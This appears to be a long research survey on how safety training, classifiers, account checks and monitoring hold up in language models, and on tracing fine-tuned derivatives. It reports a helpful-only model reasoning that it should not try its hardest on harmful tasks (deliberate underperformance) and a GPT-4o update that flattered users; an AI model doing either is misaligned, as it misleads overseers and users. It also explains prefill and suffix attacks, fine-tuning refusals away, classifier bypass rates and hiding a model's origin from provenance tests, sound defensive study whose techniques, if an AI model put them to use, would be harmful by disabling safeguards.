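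Anthropic also measured the effect of this training without outside safeguards, using single requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Mythos 5 responded harmlessly to 97.09% of the harmful requests and refused 0.03% of the harmless ones. In a longer conversation, a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, and the model declined the later parts because of what the earlier ones added up to.

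### The first few tokens

A high refusal rate does not show how thoroughly training has changed a model. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models on 330 harmful requests. The Llama chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When the researchers started the base models' replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Because the base models already continued a refusal once given its opening words, safety training only had to teach them to produce those words.

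Qi and colleagues tested whether training had resulted in this shortcut by measuring how far the chat model's predictions diverged from the base model's at each position in a harmful answer. The divergence was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones.

The probability of a reply is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening, so training can make a harmful answer very rare by changing only the opening. Suppose a model begins a harmful answer 0.1% of the time but, once it has begun, continues it 90% of the time. It will give a harmful answer 0.09% of the time in ordinary use, but 90% of the time if someone else supplies the opening. In one experiment, the Llama chat model continued harmfully in 51.5% of cases when given the first ten tokens of a harmful answer.

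Ordinary safety training does little to prevent this. People who write example answers do not start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never samples a harmful opening, so training never penalises how it would continue one. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) adds that the penalty for moving away from the starting model favours changing only a few tokens.

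Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, find another cause in the loss. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of p, the training signal raising the token's score is proportional to 1 − p. A refusal's first token might have a probability of 2% in the base model, which gives a signal of 0.98. A later token that the base model predicts with 95% probability gives a signal of only 0.05.

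In two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, in both refusals and harmful answers. But the proof by Lyu and colleagues assumes probabilities close to 1, and they treat values around 0.5 as high for ordinary language. At 0.5, the signal is still half its maximum. The proof also covers only the start of training. It explains well why early tokens change most, but less well why later tokens change so little.

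Safety training can be made less shallow. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 256 harmful requests, half the time with answers that began harmfully for up to 100 tokens and then switched to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's other behaviour. When given the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, the new model continued harmfully in 2.9% of cases, compared with 51.5% for the original, and its score on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Attacks that added optimised strings of text to the prompt still worked 18% to 19% of the time, about half as often as before on one test and under a third as often on another.

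Extending the effect of safety training further into a reply may also be the wrong goal. Lyu and colleagues found that a model can return to a harmful answer even after a long refusal if harmful text appears partway through its reply. They argue that training should teach a model to recover at any point. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead makes use of the fact that safety training mostly changes the start of a reply. It trains a model to write an assessment of the request and then a decision that governs the rest of the reply, so most of the change falls on these two parts instead of on a stock phrase.

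The original evidence comes from 7B models released by early 2024. Mythos 5 took account of earlier requests in a conversation, which a fixed opening phrase would not explain. But this behaviour does not show which of the model's token probabilities training changed.

### Drift back towards pretrained behaviour

Fine-tuning on a small amount of data can undo safety training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the size of pretraining and calls the effect elasticity. Elasticity consists of resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour. Rebound means that the further safety training moves a model from that behaviour, the faster it returns when later fine-tuning pushes the other way.

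Their theory treats a language model as a way to compress text, because text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. Suppose a model fits a pretraining dataset D₁ and a much smaller alignment dataset D₂, and a small third dataset then disturbs it. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the resulting losses of fit, then roughly

|D₁| · Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| · Δ₂

If a model is trained on 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, its fit to the alignment data worsens 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer one stretches more.

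The derivation assumes the model trains on all three datasets together, but developers train in sequence, and the pretraining text is usually absent from later fine-tuning. The theory also assumes a particular statistical distribution of the data, which the researchers list as its main limitation. The experiments are therefore more important than the theory.

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints while fine-tuning Llama models with 7, 8 and 13 billion weights, then trained each checkpoint on answers from the others. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. However, the difference ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096, and a lower loss does not necessarily mean that behaviour changes more easily.

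To test rebound, they trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of unsafe answers or negative reviews. Models trained on more of the safe or positive examples scored better at first, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The initial fall was also steeper in larger Qwen models, up to 7 billion weights, and in later pretraining checkpoints of TinyLlama.

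In these experiments, models reverted only when someone fine-tuned them on opposing data. A deployed model does not revert by itself, because its weights stay fixed.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an explanation that does not depend on a pull towards pretraining. Let a be the probability of a safe answer. Let C₊ and C₋ measure how concentrated the safe and unsafe answers are on a few tokens, calculated by squaring the token probabilities and adding them up. In the simplest case, the rebound during further fine-tuning is

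R = −a · C₊ + (1 − a) · C₋

A negative rebound R pushes the model towards unsafe answers, and a positive R pushes it towards safe ones. Suppose C₊ is 0.5 because nearly all refusals begin alike, and C₋ is 0.1 because unsafe answers vary. A model that is safe 95% of the time then has a rebound of −0.47. One that is safe 5% of the time has a rebound of +0.07, which makes its unsafe behaviour easier to reverse. The new training data also push the model, and this push cancels the rebound exactly if the data match the answers the model already gives.

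With more varied refusals and C₊ at 0.1, the first model's rebound would shrink from −0.47 to −0.09. This connects the two findings, because stock refusals that all start with "I cannot" should be easier to undo than varied ones. Huang and colleagues saw behaviour consistent with this when they varied the diversity of the fine-tuning data. They also found that a model whose safety training had worn off relearned it faster than it had first learned it, so some effect of the earlier training remained.

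Their account covers short fine-tuning runs and does not obviously predict that more pretraining strengthens the rebound. That result favours Ji and colleagues, but comes from three checkpoints of one small model. *Representational Inertia* (2026) found that supplying a fine-tuned model with its parent's internal activity at a middle layer could reverse trained behaviour, which suggests that older behaviour remains available inside the fine-tuned model.

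### System prompts and classifiers

Because safety training is imperfect and slow to revise, developers also put safeguards around the model. The simplest is a **system prompt**, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models and gave overly specific advice on using illegal drugs. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic changed the system prompt on its website, claude.ai. The change largely fixed the first problem and significantly reduced the second. Anthropic plans to address both when training future models.

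On claude.ai, which uses a system prompt, Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 98.51% of harmful requests, compared with 96.94% through the API with no system prompt. It also refused more harmless requests on claude.ai, 0.49% compared with 0.01% through the API. Companies that build on the API without an equivalent prompt do not get the improvement in harmlessness.

**Classifiers** are separate systems that check requests, replies or both, and can stop the main model from answering. Fable 5 has a two-stage classifier for cyberattacks. First, a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a specially trained language model, and the system uses both results to determine whether to block the conversation. To train the system, Anthropic collected examples of forbidden exchanges, then added variations that imitate known tricks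 and attacks generated by other models. It gave extra weight to long tasks by agents because these enable the most widespread abuse.

### One model sold as two products

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, with the same weights and price. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Fable 5 is for general use, while Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and is available only to approved organisations, at first mainly companies that defend important software.

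Fable 5's additional classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to distil the model, and the development of frontier AI. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. The main API blocks the request by default and returns a reason. Anthropic reports that the classifiers trigger in under 5% of sessions. They also flag harmless work, since most biology and chemistry requests go to the older model.

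The classifiers make a large difference to what a customer can do. In a test of attacks on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Because the classifiers triggered consistently in such tests, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8. The classifiers barely affect responses on other subjects. Without a system prompt, the two products' harmless-response rates on the general test differed by less than the margin of error.

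The classifiers are hard but not impossible to bypass. An automated attacker completed 5% of a set of simple cyber tasks with Fable 5, and 57% with Opus 4.8 and its default safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, got answers to single forbidden questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes complete several steps of a longer attack, but could not reliably complete a whole one. In a public contest, about 100,000 attempts against similar classifiers on Opus 4.8 produced two methods that each worked on one task. Contestants could not automate their attempts through the API or rewind the conversation after a block, so a well-equipped attacker might do better.

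Anthropic can combine these safeguards differently without retraining the model. It planned a version for selected biology researchers without the biology and chemistry classifiers but with the cyber ones. In September, it used the same two-product arrangement for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, according to their *System Card* (2026).

### Account checks, monitoring and withdrawal

Selling a less restricted product requires account checks, because the same question can come from a security engineer or a criminal. Anthropic vets Mythos 5 customers and runs a separate verification programme for people who want to use Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity work.

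Monitoring can catch misuse that no single request reveals, such as an attack split across many conversations. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days, including that of business customers. It says it will delete the data after that in almost all cases, log every time a person views it, and not train models on it. Customers who want access to a more capable model therefore have less privacy.

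As a last resort, a developer can **withdraw** a deployed model. OpenAI reverted an April 2025 update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month and which OpenAI could not recall. A government can also force a withdrawal. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under a US export-control directive days after launching them. Anthropic later restored both models.

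### Versions without refusal training

If a model refuses a question about viruses, testers cannot tell whether it knew the answer. Developers therefore keep internal versions, which Anthropic calls **helpful-only** models, that answer harmful requests. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used a helpful-only model in the tests and expert trials where the normal model might have refused, and ran other tests on the finished model. Helpful-only models are also useful as attackers, and a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7 served as the automated attacker that tested Fable 5's classifiers.

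Anthropic makes helpful-only versions of its models by training the refusals away, but some hesitation remains. A model graded 2,440 test transcripts for signs of deliberate underperformance, and researchers read the nine that scored highest. In six, the helpful-only model considered refusing but then did the task. In two, it reasoned that it should not try its hardest at the harmful part. Anthropic thinks this had little effect on its risk assessment.

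The hesitation might be a trace of safety training that survived deliberate removal, which would suggest that the training affects more than the first few tokens of a response. It could also come from pretraining, since base models refuse some harmful requests before any safety training.

### Who can remove each safeguard

Classifiers and account checks work only when people use a model through a service that runs them. Anthropic judges that a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of getting access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Someone who stole the weights would have much the same freedom as someone who downloads an open-weight model.

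| Safeguard | Where it lives | Who can remove it in a hosted service | Who can remove it in an open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps in knowledge from data filtering | weights | the developer; customers may weaken it where the service offers fine-tuning | anyone with suitable training text and hardware |
| Refusals and other trained behaviour | weights | the developer; customers may weaken it where the service offers fine-tuning | anyone able to fine-tune the model |
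| System prompt | text added before the conversation | the developer, or an API customer who writes their own | anyone who runs the model |
| Input and output classifiers | software running beside the model | the developer | anyone who runs the model |
| Account checks | the developer's sign-up process | the developer | no check applies to downloaded copies |
| Monitoring and stored logs | the developer's servers | the developer | whoever runs a copy decides whether to keep logs |
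| Withdrawal of a bad version | the developer's control of its servers | the developer | nobody can recall existing copies |

Casper and colleagues consider it valuable for developers to publish classifiers alongside open weights, because companies that want a safe product can use them, but they point out that anyone with the model can easily switch them off. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note that many standard safety procedures assume a developer can restrict access, monitor use or reverse a release. Because publishing the weights takes those options away, they argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that a developer should act on signs of dangerous ability earlier than with a hosted model.

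## What counts as a derivative, and how derivatives are traced

Developers can make a derivative from another model's weights or outputs in several ways. These methods differ in how much of the original model they keep, which affects how easily an outsider can later work out where the derivative came from.

### What each kind does to the weights

Let θ stand for all the weights of the parent model. Further training produces a model with weights

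θ′ = θ + Δ

where Δ is the change in each weight. Most kinds of derivative fit this formula and differ in what Δ can be.

In a **full fine-tune**, training can change every weight, so Δ contains as many numbers as the parent has weights. The result is a complete model of the same size.

**Continued pretraining** also changes every weight. It differs from fine-tuning mainly in its data, which is ordinary text such as medical papers or computer code, often billions of tokens long.

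An **adapter** restricts Δ so that it takes far fewer numbers to store. The usual method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A model's weights are arranged in large rectangular tables called matrices. For one such matrix W₀, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the formula

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

Training leaves W₀ fixed and changes only B and A. The rank is r, and α scales the adapter's effect.

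Suppose W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each contains 65,536 numbers, so the adapter has 131,072, about 0.8% as many as W₀. At two bytes per number, the adapter takes up a quarter of a megabyte, compared with 34 megabytes for the full matrix.

The product of B and A is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so even a small adapter can change all 16.8 million weights. It can't change them independently, because every row of the product is a weighted sum of the same 16 rows of A. At rank 2,048, the adapter would have as many numbers as the matrix it modifies.

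The maker of an adapter can publish it alone, in which case users also need the parent model. The maker can also add the adapter's changes to the parent's weights and publish the complete model, which then looks much like a full fine-tune.

A **merge** combines the weights of several models. The simplest merge is a weighted average, with shares w₁, …, wₖ that add up to 1. If all the models are fine-tunes of the same parent, the average is

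θ_merge = w₁(θ + Δ₁) + … + wₖ(θ + Δₖ) = θ + w₁Δ₁ + … + wₖΔₖ

The merge is therefore the common parent plus an average of the changes. Other merges take whole layers from different models.

A **quantised copy** stores each weight with fewer bits. In a simple version, the software chooses a step size s and rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of s. If s is 0.01, a weight of 0.0137 becomes 0.01. Δ is only rounding error, and quantising requires no training. With four bits per weight instead of sixteen, a 32B model shrinks from 64 gigabytes to about 16.

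A **distilled student** is a model trained on the outputs of another model, its teacher. The student may start from random weights or from a model unrelated to the teacher, so θ in the formula stands for the student's starting weights, not the teacher's. Olmo 3 Think, for example, started from Olmo 3 Base, but its main teachers were other developers' models.

### Hard cases

An unaltered re-upload has a Δ of zero, so it is a copy, not a derivative. Quantised copies are derivatives, but researchers disagree about whether to count them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as derived if its maker further trained, quantised or merged another model's weights. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) leaves out copies repackaged for personal computers, because these would inflate the number of fine-tunes.

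A merged model is a derivative of every model that went into it, even one that supplied only 5% of the average, so its ancestry is a network rather than a tree. Measuring each parent's contribution is an unsolved problem, according to Casper and colleagues.

A derivative can also be trained for longer than its parent was. If someone takes a base model trained on 1 trillion tokens and trains it on another 5 trillion, the result is still a derivative because its training began from the parent's weights. This is true even though the two models may behave very differently. A definition based on similar behaviour would be hard to apply, since unrelated models can also behave alike.

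Sharing a name or a design does not make one model a derivative of another. Llama 3.1 70B has the same general design as Llama 2 70B and comes from the same company, but a comparison of their weights found no sign that one was built from the other.

The most difficult case is a student model trained on its teacher's outputs but with none of its weights. Longpre and colleagues' definition excludes it. Including it makes sense for tracing where a model's behaviour came from, but the wider definition has no clear limit. It could also cover models such as Arcee's Trinity, whose pretraining text came partly from other models. Listing a model's parent and its teachers separately is more informative than arguing over a single label.

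### Hidden traits in a teacher's outputs

A student model can pick up traits from its teacher that nobody can see in the training text. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard replies that contain anything but numbers, then fine-tune a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

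Cloud and colleagues found that the effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model. A simplified calculation shows why this would matter. Suppose the student starts with weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + Δ, where Δ is small. For a given input, let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by

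step = η · JᵀJΔ

where η is a small positive number. To see whether this step points in the same direction as the teacher's change, multiply the two together:

Δ · step = η · ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, whatever the input. Training on lists of numbers can therefore make the student more like the teacher overall, including in its preference for owls. If the student starts from unrelated weights, its outputs respond differently to changes in the weights, so the argument no longer applies. Even with shared starting weights, the calculation covers only one small training step and doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will appear.

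Several later experiments fit this explanation. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen model to count the letters in words, then had this "teacher" answer unrelated questions. Training another copy of the same Qwen model on those answers made it better at counting letters, though it remained far worse than the teacher. A Nemotron model trained on outputs from the same kind of teacher scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control. Direct training on the task raised Nemotron's score to 80.9%, so it was capable of learning to count letters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

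But a shared parent is not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested small Pythia models with about 160 million weights each. They compared students trained on numbers from a biased teacher with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table gives the share of runs in which the student's preference for the animal was stronger than in any control, and the typical increase in the probability of naming the animal in those runs.

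| What the teacher and student shared | Runs that beat every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| the same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| starting weights, but a different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| order of training data, but different starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Some transfer occurred even between Pythia and OLMo models, which differ in design and training data. Most of these effects were small, but one run in which the models shared neither starting weights nor data order produced an increase of 61 points.

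Researchers have also disagreed about whether the effect results from using adapters. Nief and colleagues argued that it does, because it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights and was weak at very low and very high adapter ranks. It was also sensitive to the system prompt. A student trained with Qwen's standard system prompt named the wolf in up to 50% of its answers when that prompt was present, but in only about 13% when it was absent.

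Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the comparison but chose the best learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for each rank. With this change, the effect weakened steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Full fine-tuning could also transfer the preference, but it needed far more data. Tang and colleagues also produced the effect without adapters. Adapters therefore seem to strengthen subliminal learning but are not its cause.

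Traits can pass between model families more easily when the training data is ordinary prose. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment in which a teacher model with a hidden preference answered everyday questions, and filters removed every answer that seemed to reveal it. Models from other families still picked up the preference when trained on the remaining answers. On closer reading, people and other models could often spot faint traces of the preference in those answers, so the transfer may be ordinary learning from clues the filters missed.

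For someone tracing a model's origins, a teacher matters most when it shares a parent with the student. A company that distils one Qwen derivative into another may pass on a flaw that inspecting the training text would not reveal. The risk is smaller, but not zero, if the student comes from an unrelated family.

### The family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and drew family trees from the parent models that uploaders had declared. The collection includes image and speech models as well as language models.

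One tree starts from an IBM Granite 3.1 model and contains 146 derivatives. The original has 18 direct children, 5 of them fine-tunes and 13 quantised copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, have children, and their descendants extend the tree to five generations. In the wider collection, too, quantised copies and adapters rarely have descendants. Some lines of descent are much longer, with a few reaching nearly 40 generations.

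The most popular parent models have changed quickly. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and counted their new derivatives each month. Alibaba's Qwen models were the parents of 1% of the new derivatives in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%.

For these figures, Lambert and Brand counted only derivatives that named one of the tracked models as their parent and had more than five downloads. Spam still got through and distorted the June 2024 figures. The 69% is for a single month. From May 2025 to March 2026, Qwen's share was at least 40% and growing slowly. Even so, a flaw in a popular Qwen model could now reach a large share of new derivatives.

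Many derivatives have hardly any users, so counting models and counting downloads give different results. Longpre and colleagues studied 2,875 of the most downloaded models, which accounted for about half of all downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. People checked each model's documentation to find out how it was built. Fine-tuned models received 21% of downloads, models with continued pretraining 16% and quantised models 4%.

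Longpre and colleagues also report that 7% of downloads went to models that had been through two or more rounds of modification. This figure is uncertain because the shares they list for different second-round methods add up to 16%. It also covers only the most popular models, and long chains of obscure fine-tunes would barely affect it.

Many downloads come from groups that repackage other people's models. Three of them, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, received more than 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. Someone who downloads a model from one of these groups may never visit the original developer's page, which has the warnings and test results.

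### How licences and documentation change

Information about a model often gets lost from one generation to the next. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences listed for parent and child models across 320,065 links and found that they differed in 15% of them, or about 48,000 cases. Most changes loosened the terms. When they arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the changes, 84% of the changes went from a licence earlier in the order to a later one. Licences for Gemma and several Llama models came near the start, and open-source and Creative Commons licences came near the end.

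The Gemma licence, for example, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who shares a derivative to pass on a copy of the agreement. When a child of a Gemma model listed a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such conditions. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement. Some uploaders may also have accepted a default or not read the original terms, and the data are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

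Derivatives also tend to have less documentation than their parents. On Hugging Face, a parent's model card (its description) is on average about twice as long as its derivative's, and about 30% of derivatives' cards contain a phrase such as "automatically generated". A user who reads only the derivative's card may learn little about how the parent was tested or what its licence forbids.

### Declared parents

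The easiest way to find a model's parent is to read its "base_model" tag on Hugging Face. The family trees and Lambert and Brand's monthly counts both rely on these tags, but uploaders can leave them blank, make a mistake or lie. *TokenPrint* (2026) notes that model cards may omit the checkpoint a fine-tune started from. Nobody knows how many derivatives have missing or false tags, so counts based on the tags have an unknown error rate.

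### Comparing weights

If both models' weights are available, researchers can test directly whether the models are related. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) developed a method based on the order of a model's hidden units, the small components that make up each layer.

The order of these units is arbitrary. If someone shuffles them and rearranges the connecting weights to match, the model gives exactly the same outputs. When two models start from different random weights, there is no reason for unit 500 in one to resemble unit 500 in the other. But fine-tuning normally keeps the units in the same order, so a derivative's units still line up with its parent's.

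The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. It then measures how closely the pairs follow the original order, using the rank correlation

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units in the layer, and dᵢ is the difference in position between unit i and its partner. ρ is 1 if every unit pairs with the one in the same position, and it should be close to 0 for unrelated models. The researchers convert ρ into a p-value, the probability of seeing such a strong match by chance, and combine the results from all the layers.

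Zhu and colleagues tried the method on all 210 pairs of 21 models that share Llama 7B's architecture. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models, Llemma, started from Llama 2 and trained on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 itself had trained on. The researchers also trained two OLMo models on the same data from different random weights, and the method correctly classified them as unrelated.

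The method helped settle the origin of Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral. Its weights matched those of Llama 2 70B, again with a p-value too small to represent. When Zhu and colleagues compared Llama 2 70B with two other models of the same design, including Llama 3.1 70B, the p-values were above 0.5, as expected for unrelated models.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this version of the test by shuffling the hidden units, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second version. In many models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, and the model multiplies their results together. Anyone who shuffles the units has to reorder both sets in the same way, or the model stops working properly. The second test pairs one model's units with the other's twice, once using each set of weights, and checks whether the two pairings agree. The pairings agree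 in related models, even after a shuffle.

This version also works when the two models have different designs. It identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to build the smaller Llama 3.2 models. It still recognised a Llama 2 derivative after the researchers replaced one of its internal blocks with a wider one trained from scratch, a test they repeated for each of the model's 32 layers. But the second test has no mathematical guarantee, and someone may find a way to disguise the weights from it.

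A match shows that two models are related, but not which came first or whether both descend from a third. Investigators need release dates or other records to establish the order or a shared ancestor. Weight comparison also cannot detect distillation into an unrelated model, because the student and teacher share no weights. Zhu and colleagues deliberately count such a pair as independent.

Comparing each of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face with every other would take about 1.7 trillion tests. Investigators can narrow the search by size and design, but Casper and colleagues consider continuous monitoring of the whole site impractical with current methods.

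### Comparing outputs

Outsiders can't inspect a hosted model's weights, but they can question it and compare its answers with those of a suspected parent. General similarity is a poor guide to parentage, however. Zhu and colleagues found that, by one common measure, the outputs of two unrelated models were closer to Llama 2's than were those of CodeLlama, a Llama 2 derivative.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, look for shared mistakes instead. Their method starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and selects 40 that the suspected parent gets wrong in a distinctive way. The parent must consistently and confidently choose the same wrong answer when the options are reordered, and an unrelated model must rarely choose it. Investigators then ask the suspect model these 40 questions. In one example with Qwen2.5 7B as the parent, its instruction-tuned version matched the parent's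 answer on 39 of the 40 questions, while a separately trained Qwen3 model matched it on 10.

The researchers tested Stemma on 770 pairs of models, 98 of which were related. The related models included fine-tunes, adapters, merges, quantised copies and distilled models. The table shows the share of related pairs that Stemma and four earlier methods each detected at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs as related.

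| Method | Suspected parent is a base model | Suspected parent is an instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 0% | 38.8% |
| LLMPrint | 2.0% | 14.3% |
| Model Provenance Testing | 2.0% | 32.7% |
| ZeroPrint | 2.0% | 46.9% |
| Stemma | 91.8% | 85.7% |

The earlier methods nearly always failed when the parent was a base model. They failed mainly because the base model received plain text while many of its derivatives received questions in a chat format, which changed the wording of their answers. When every model received plain text, the best earlier method detected 81.6% of related pairs, compared with 89.8% for Stemma.

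A false-alarm rate of 1% is still too high for searching a large collection. Suppose an investigator tests 10,000 models, of which 100 really are derivatives of the suspected parent. At Stemma's overall detection rate of 87.8%, the test would find about 88 of them but also flag 99 unrelated models, so more than half of the flagged models would be false alarms. The test is more useful when the investigator already has another reason to suspect a particular model.

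Stemma also assumes that nobody is trying to evade it. Its questions come from a public set, so a developer could train a derivative to answer them differently, or detect the questions and change the replies. Zhang and colleagues warn against using a match as the only basis for an accusation.

Derivatives are also hard to trace because two models can resemble each other if they learned from much of the same text. *TokenPrint* compares the tokens to which models assign the highest probability in response to 250 factual prompts. This comparison can suggest which models are probably related, but the paper does not treat it as proof of a model's exact origin.

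### Marking models in advance

A developer can also prepare for a dispute before releasing a model, for example by adding a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights or outputs that identifies the model. Some output watermarks depend on special software for choosing each token, which anyone running the model can switch off. According to Casper and colleagues, common modifications such as fine-tuning, merging and quantisation can make current watermarks for a model's text undetectable.

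Developers could instead keep cryptographic records that prove how they trained a model, including which checkpoint they started from, but producing such proofs for a large training run currently takes far too much computing. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded language models of 2025 and found that none mentioned a method for tracing the model after release.

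## Whether safety survives when a model is modified

A derivative may answer harmful requests for one of three reasons. Its maker may have accidentally weakened an assistant's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless data. Somebody may have removed the refusals on purpose. Or its maker may have started from a base model, which never had refusal training.

A developer who fine-tunes a base model without safety examples has skipped safety training rather than removed it. Suppose a company fine-tunes Olmo 3 Base only on its customer-service conversations. The resulting assistant may answer dangerous questions because the company left out a step that Ai2 takes when it builds its own assistants. The fine-tuning may also have weakened the base model's own refusals, but no developer had designed and tested those as a safeguard.

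Testers need the parent model's score to interpret a derivative's. A derivative that answers 60% of harmful requests has lost much of its parent's safety if the parent was an assistant that answered 2%, but little if the parent was a base model that answered 50%. If a developer publishes the base model alongside the assistant, anyone who wants a model without refusals can start from the base model, however firmly the developer has fixed refusals in the assistant. Only protections already in the base model, such as gaps in its knowledge left by filtering the pretraining data, apply to both.

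According to the tests that Casper and colleagues reviewed, deliberately removing refusal training from current open-weight models takes few resources and is largely effective. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusal training by accident, which is easier to miss because the person doing the fine-tuning isn't looking for it. Tse and colleagues list this accidental loss as an accident risk, separate from tampering.

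### Harmless data and weaker refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence that fine-tuning can make a model less safe by accident. They fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo (through OpenAI's service) on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests, based on what Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5.

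After one pass through Alpaca, the share of replies with the worst rating rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. With Dolly, it rose to 12.1% for Llama and 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Larger training steps and smaller batches, which a developer might choose without thinking about safety, generally made the damage worse. Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, so a company that checked only a few kinds of request could miss much of the loss.

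Two years later, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) examined how reliable such measurements are in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a Mistral model with 7 billion on 14,624 examples each from Alpaca and Dolly. They repeated every run with five random seeds, which determine the random elements of training, and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. Together with a further experiment on the Llama model, these runs produced 150 checkpoints, which they tested on 440 harmful instructions in 44 categories.

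Fine-tuning increased compliance for every combination of model and data, but the size of the increase depended partly on chance. After four passes through the Dolly dataset, the Llama model carried out 73% of the instructions with one random seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 instructions between two models that a developer would consider the same. Scores also varied when the researchers tested a single model repeatedly, and generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. One model produced a reprimand the first time it was given a hateful request and complied the second time. Comparing a single run before a remedy with a single run after it can therefore easily make a useless remedy look effective.

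The scores also don't distinguish a model's willingness to comply from the actual harm in its answer. One model, asked for insults to use against a relative at dinner, made a vague remark about the economy, and the automatic judge counted this as carrying out the request.

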